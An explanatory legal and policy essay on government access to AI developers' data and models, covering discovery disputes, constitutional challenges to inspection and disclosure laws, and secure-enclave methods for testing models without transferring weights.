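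The *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI shows how access can fail even after a company grants it. OpenAI provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) where the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data. The lawyers had spent more than 150 hours on this when the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. Each side blamed the other. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to confirm or deny facts about individual articles, and OpenAI objected that this amounted to nearly 500 million requests. OpenAI eventually agreed to do more of the searching itself, using web addresses and six-word sequences from the articles. These searches could miss paraphrases of the articles on other sites.

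Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges deciding disputes over access. The judge first asks whether the requester lacks the evidence to prove the claim but could prove it with the same access the company has. If so, the judge measures the benefit of the requested access by what it would cost to obtain the equivalent independently, and divides that by the financial risk to the company. The judge then compares this ratio with the ratio for the least access that could reproduce the basis of the claim.

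Suppose full access to the training data would save the newspapers $50 million but give OpenAI a 5% chance of losing a secret worth $500 million. The expected loss is $25 million, so the ratio of savings to expected loss is 2. If a targeted search would save the newspapers $3 million with an expected loss of $1 million, its ratio is 3, so the judge would reject full access and allow the search. OpenAI could still propose a safer alternative if it worked equally well.

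The test usefully forces a company to put a price on its secrecy. But the company knows best what its secrets are worth and how likely they are to leak, so it could inflate the figure, and the judge would be as poorly informed as before.

### Compelled speech

American developers can also argue that a law is unconstitutional. A federal law might, for example, place two resident inspectors at every developer that trains models above a certain size. The inspectors could read logs and messages, attend meetings and question engineers. Each developer would also have to assess the risks of its in-house models in writing, and the agency could publish what it learned if the public interest required it.

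The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts use three main tests for laws that compel speech, and the outcome often depends on which test a court applies.

| Test | Usually applies to | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's products | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, without an undue burden |
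| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states, considered a law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court decided that this forced the companies to give opinions on controversial subjects, so it applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional.

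A year later the same court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld Oregon's requirement that manufacturers file drug-price reports, including explanations of why prices had risen. It classified the reports as commercial speech because they concerned products on the market. Oregon didn't have to prove that the law had lowered prices. The court considered it common sense that the reports would reduce information asymmetries and help buyers negotiate. It added that satisfying consumers' curiosity would not generally be enough to justify a disclosure requirement, so a state defending an AI law should be ready to explain what people will do with the information. One of the three judges thought the requirement to explain pricing failed strict scrutiny.

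xAI wants courts to treat California's training-data law like the social media law. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but the company had to show that it was likely to. He complained of its "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. He did not rule that the law was constitutional.

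xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

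The court's reasoning in the xAI case will matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The Supreme Court could also change the rules. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the drug industry has asked the Court to review the Oregon decision, including whether correcting "information asymmetries" about a product is enough to justify a reporting law. In June the justices asked the federal government for its opinion.

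Most of the hypothetical inspection law should survive a free-speech challenge, because an inspector who reads a log doesn't make the developer say anything. The requirement to write a risk assessment is more vulnerable. The developer must give a judgment on a contested subject, about models that aren't for sale, so a court might not treat the assessment as commercial speech. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring developers to report only facts, such as which tests they ran and the results, and having the inspectors write the assessment.

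### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment normally requires officials to get a warrant before searching a business. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, the Supreme Court allowed an exception for closely regulated industries under three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

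In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court read the exception narrowly. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. It struck down the ordinance because hotel owners could be punished for refusing a demand without first having a chance to contest it before a neutral decision-maker.

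A developer would argue that AI companies are like hotels, since the state disclosure laws are new and nobody needs a license to train a model. The government would answer that advanced AI poses a clear danger to the public, while the Court said hotels do not. The developer probably has the better argument until Congress regulates the industry much more thoroughly.

But the inspection law doesn't have to depend on the exception. It could let the developer challenge a demand for documents before a judge, and require it to preserve its logs in the meantime. Inspectors could get an administrative warrant to enter the premises over the developer's objection. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), such a warrant can be based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a crime. This procedure is poorly suited to inspectors attending meetings every day. To allow that, Congress would do better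 to create a license and make access one of its conditions, as it did for nuclear plants.

### Taking trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data that pesticide makers submitted to the government, the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets. Whether publishing the data was a taking depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. Publication could be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality at the time, but not if the law had already said that officials might publish the data. Even when there was a taking, the company could seek compensation but couldn't block the disclosure.

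Inspection would probably not be a taking if inspectors keep the developer's secrets confidential, because the secrets keep their value. The publication clause is riskier, because a developer could argue that it chose its training methods before the law existed and expected to keep them private. That argument is weaker for secrets created after the law, or if the law grants a license in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court explained *Monsanto* as an exchange in which the company accepted disclosure in return for permission to sell a dangerous product.

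Courts have recently rejected challenges brought before any secret was disclosed. The Ninth Circuit unanimously rejected the drug industry's claim that every use of Oregon's public-interest exception would be a taking. Judge Bernal found xAI's similar claim too abstract, according to PPC Land. A company that could identify a specific secret and the value it lost would have a stronger case. In 2002, another federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have led to the publication of cigarette makers' ingredient lists.

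The inspectors' office might be a more ordinary kind of taking, because it permanently occupies space in the company's building. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) suggests that the government can require access for inspections as a condition of a permit. Without a permit system, the agency could pay the company rent for the office.

### Ways to test a model without receiving it

In the simplest arrangement, examiners work in a locked room at the developer's office, on a computer with no internet connection. Lawyers in patent cases already read source code this way. The arrangement keeps the weights in the building, but the developer controls the machine and may be able to see the examiners' questions.

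A remote interface to the developer's servers could give examiners the "de facto white-box" access described earlier. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, already offers researchers this kind of access to very large open-weight models, so the method works at scale, though the weights of those models are already public. Detailed results can reveal part of a model. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used probability data from OpenAI's public interface to reconstruct one layer of each of two small models for less than $20. Developers therefore have good reason to limit how much data leaves the interface.

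A cryptographic proof can show that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer without revealing the weights, but generating one is still slow. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported generating such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 answers would take 104 days on one machine, and frontier models are far larger. The developer would also see the questions, because it runs the computation.

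The sealed processor area described earlier, also called a secure enclave, can hide the questions from the developer as well as the weights from the examiner. Suppose the AI Office wants to ask a closed model 10,000 secret questions about pathogens:

1. The Office and the developer agree on a testing program, and each computes its hash.
2. The developer loads the program into an enclave on its own server. The processor issues a signed statement that includes the program's hash.
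3. Both sides check the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compare the hash with their own.
4. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them. The Office does the same with its questions and marking scheme.
5. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts both, asks the questions, marks the answers and computes a hash of the weights.
6. The enclave releases only a signed result, for example that 37 of the 10,000 answers were dangerous, together with the hash of the weights.
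7. The program deletes the weights and questions, and the Office later compares the hash with that of the public service.

The developer never learns the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them, and the Office never holds the weights. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has run a pilot of this kind with Anthropic and AISI, using low-risk stand-ins for the model and the questions. The pilot showed that the procedure works, but nobody appears to have published what it costs for a frontier model.

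Cai and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 15%, which suggests that extra computing would be a small part of the total cost. If a test normally used $200,000 of computing, the slowdown would add $6,000 to $30,000. But they measured a small model. A frontier model runs on many processors at once, and the links between them must be secure too. Adapting the developer's software to this setup would probably cost more than the slowdown.

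Both sides still have to trust the chip maker and the testing program. A flaw in the program could leak the weights to the Office or the questions to the developer. Because the developer owns the server, the Office also has to worry about physical tampering. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, a dishonest developer could forge the signed statement and read the questions. The Office could guard against this by having an inspector watch the server during the test, or by using a machine in a data center that neither side controls. The second option would require the developer to send its encrypted weights off-site.
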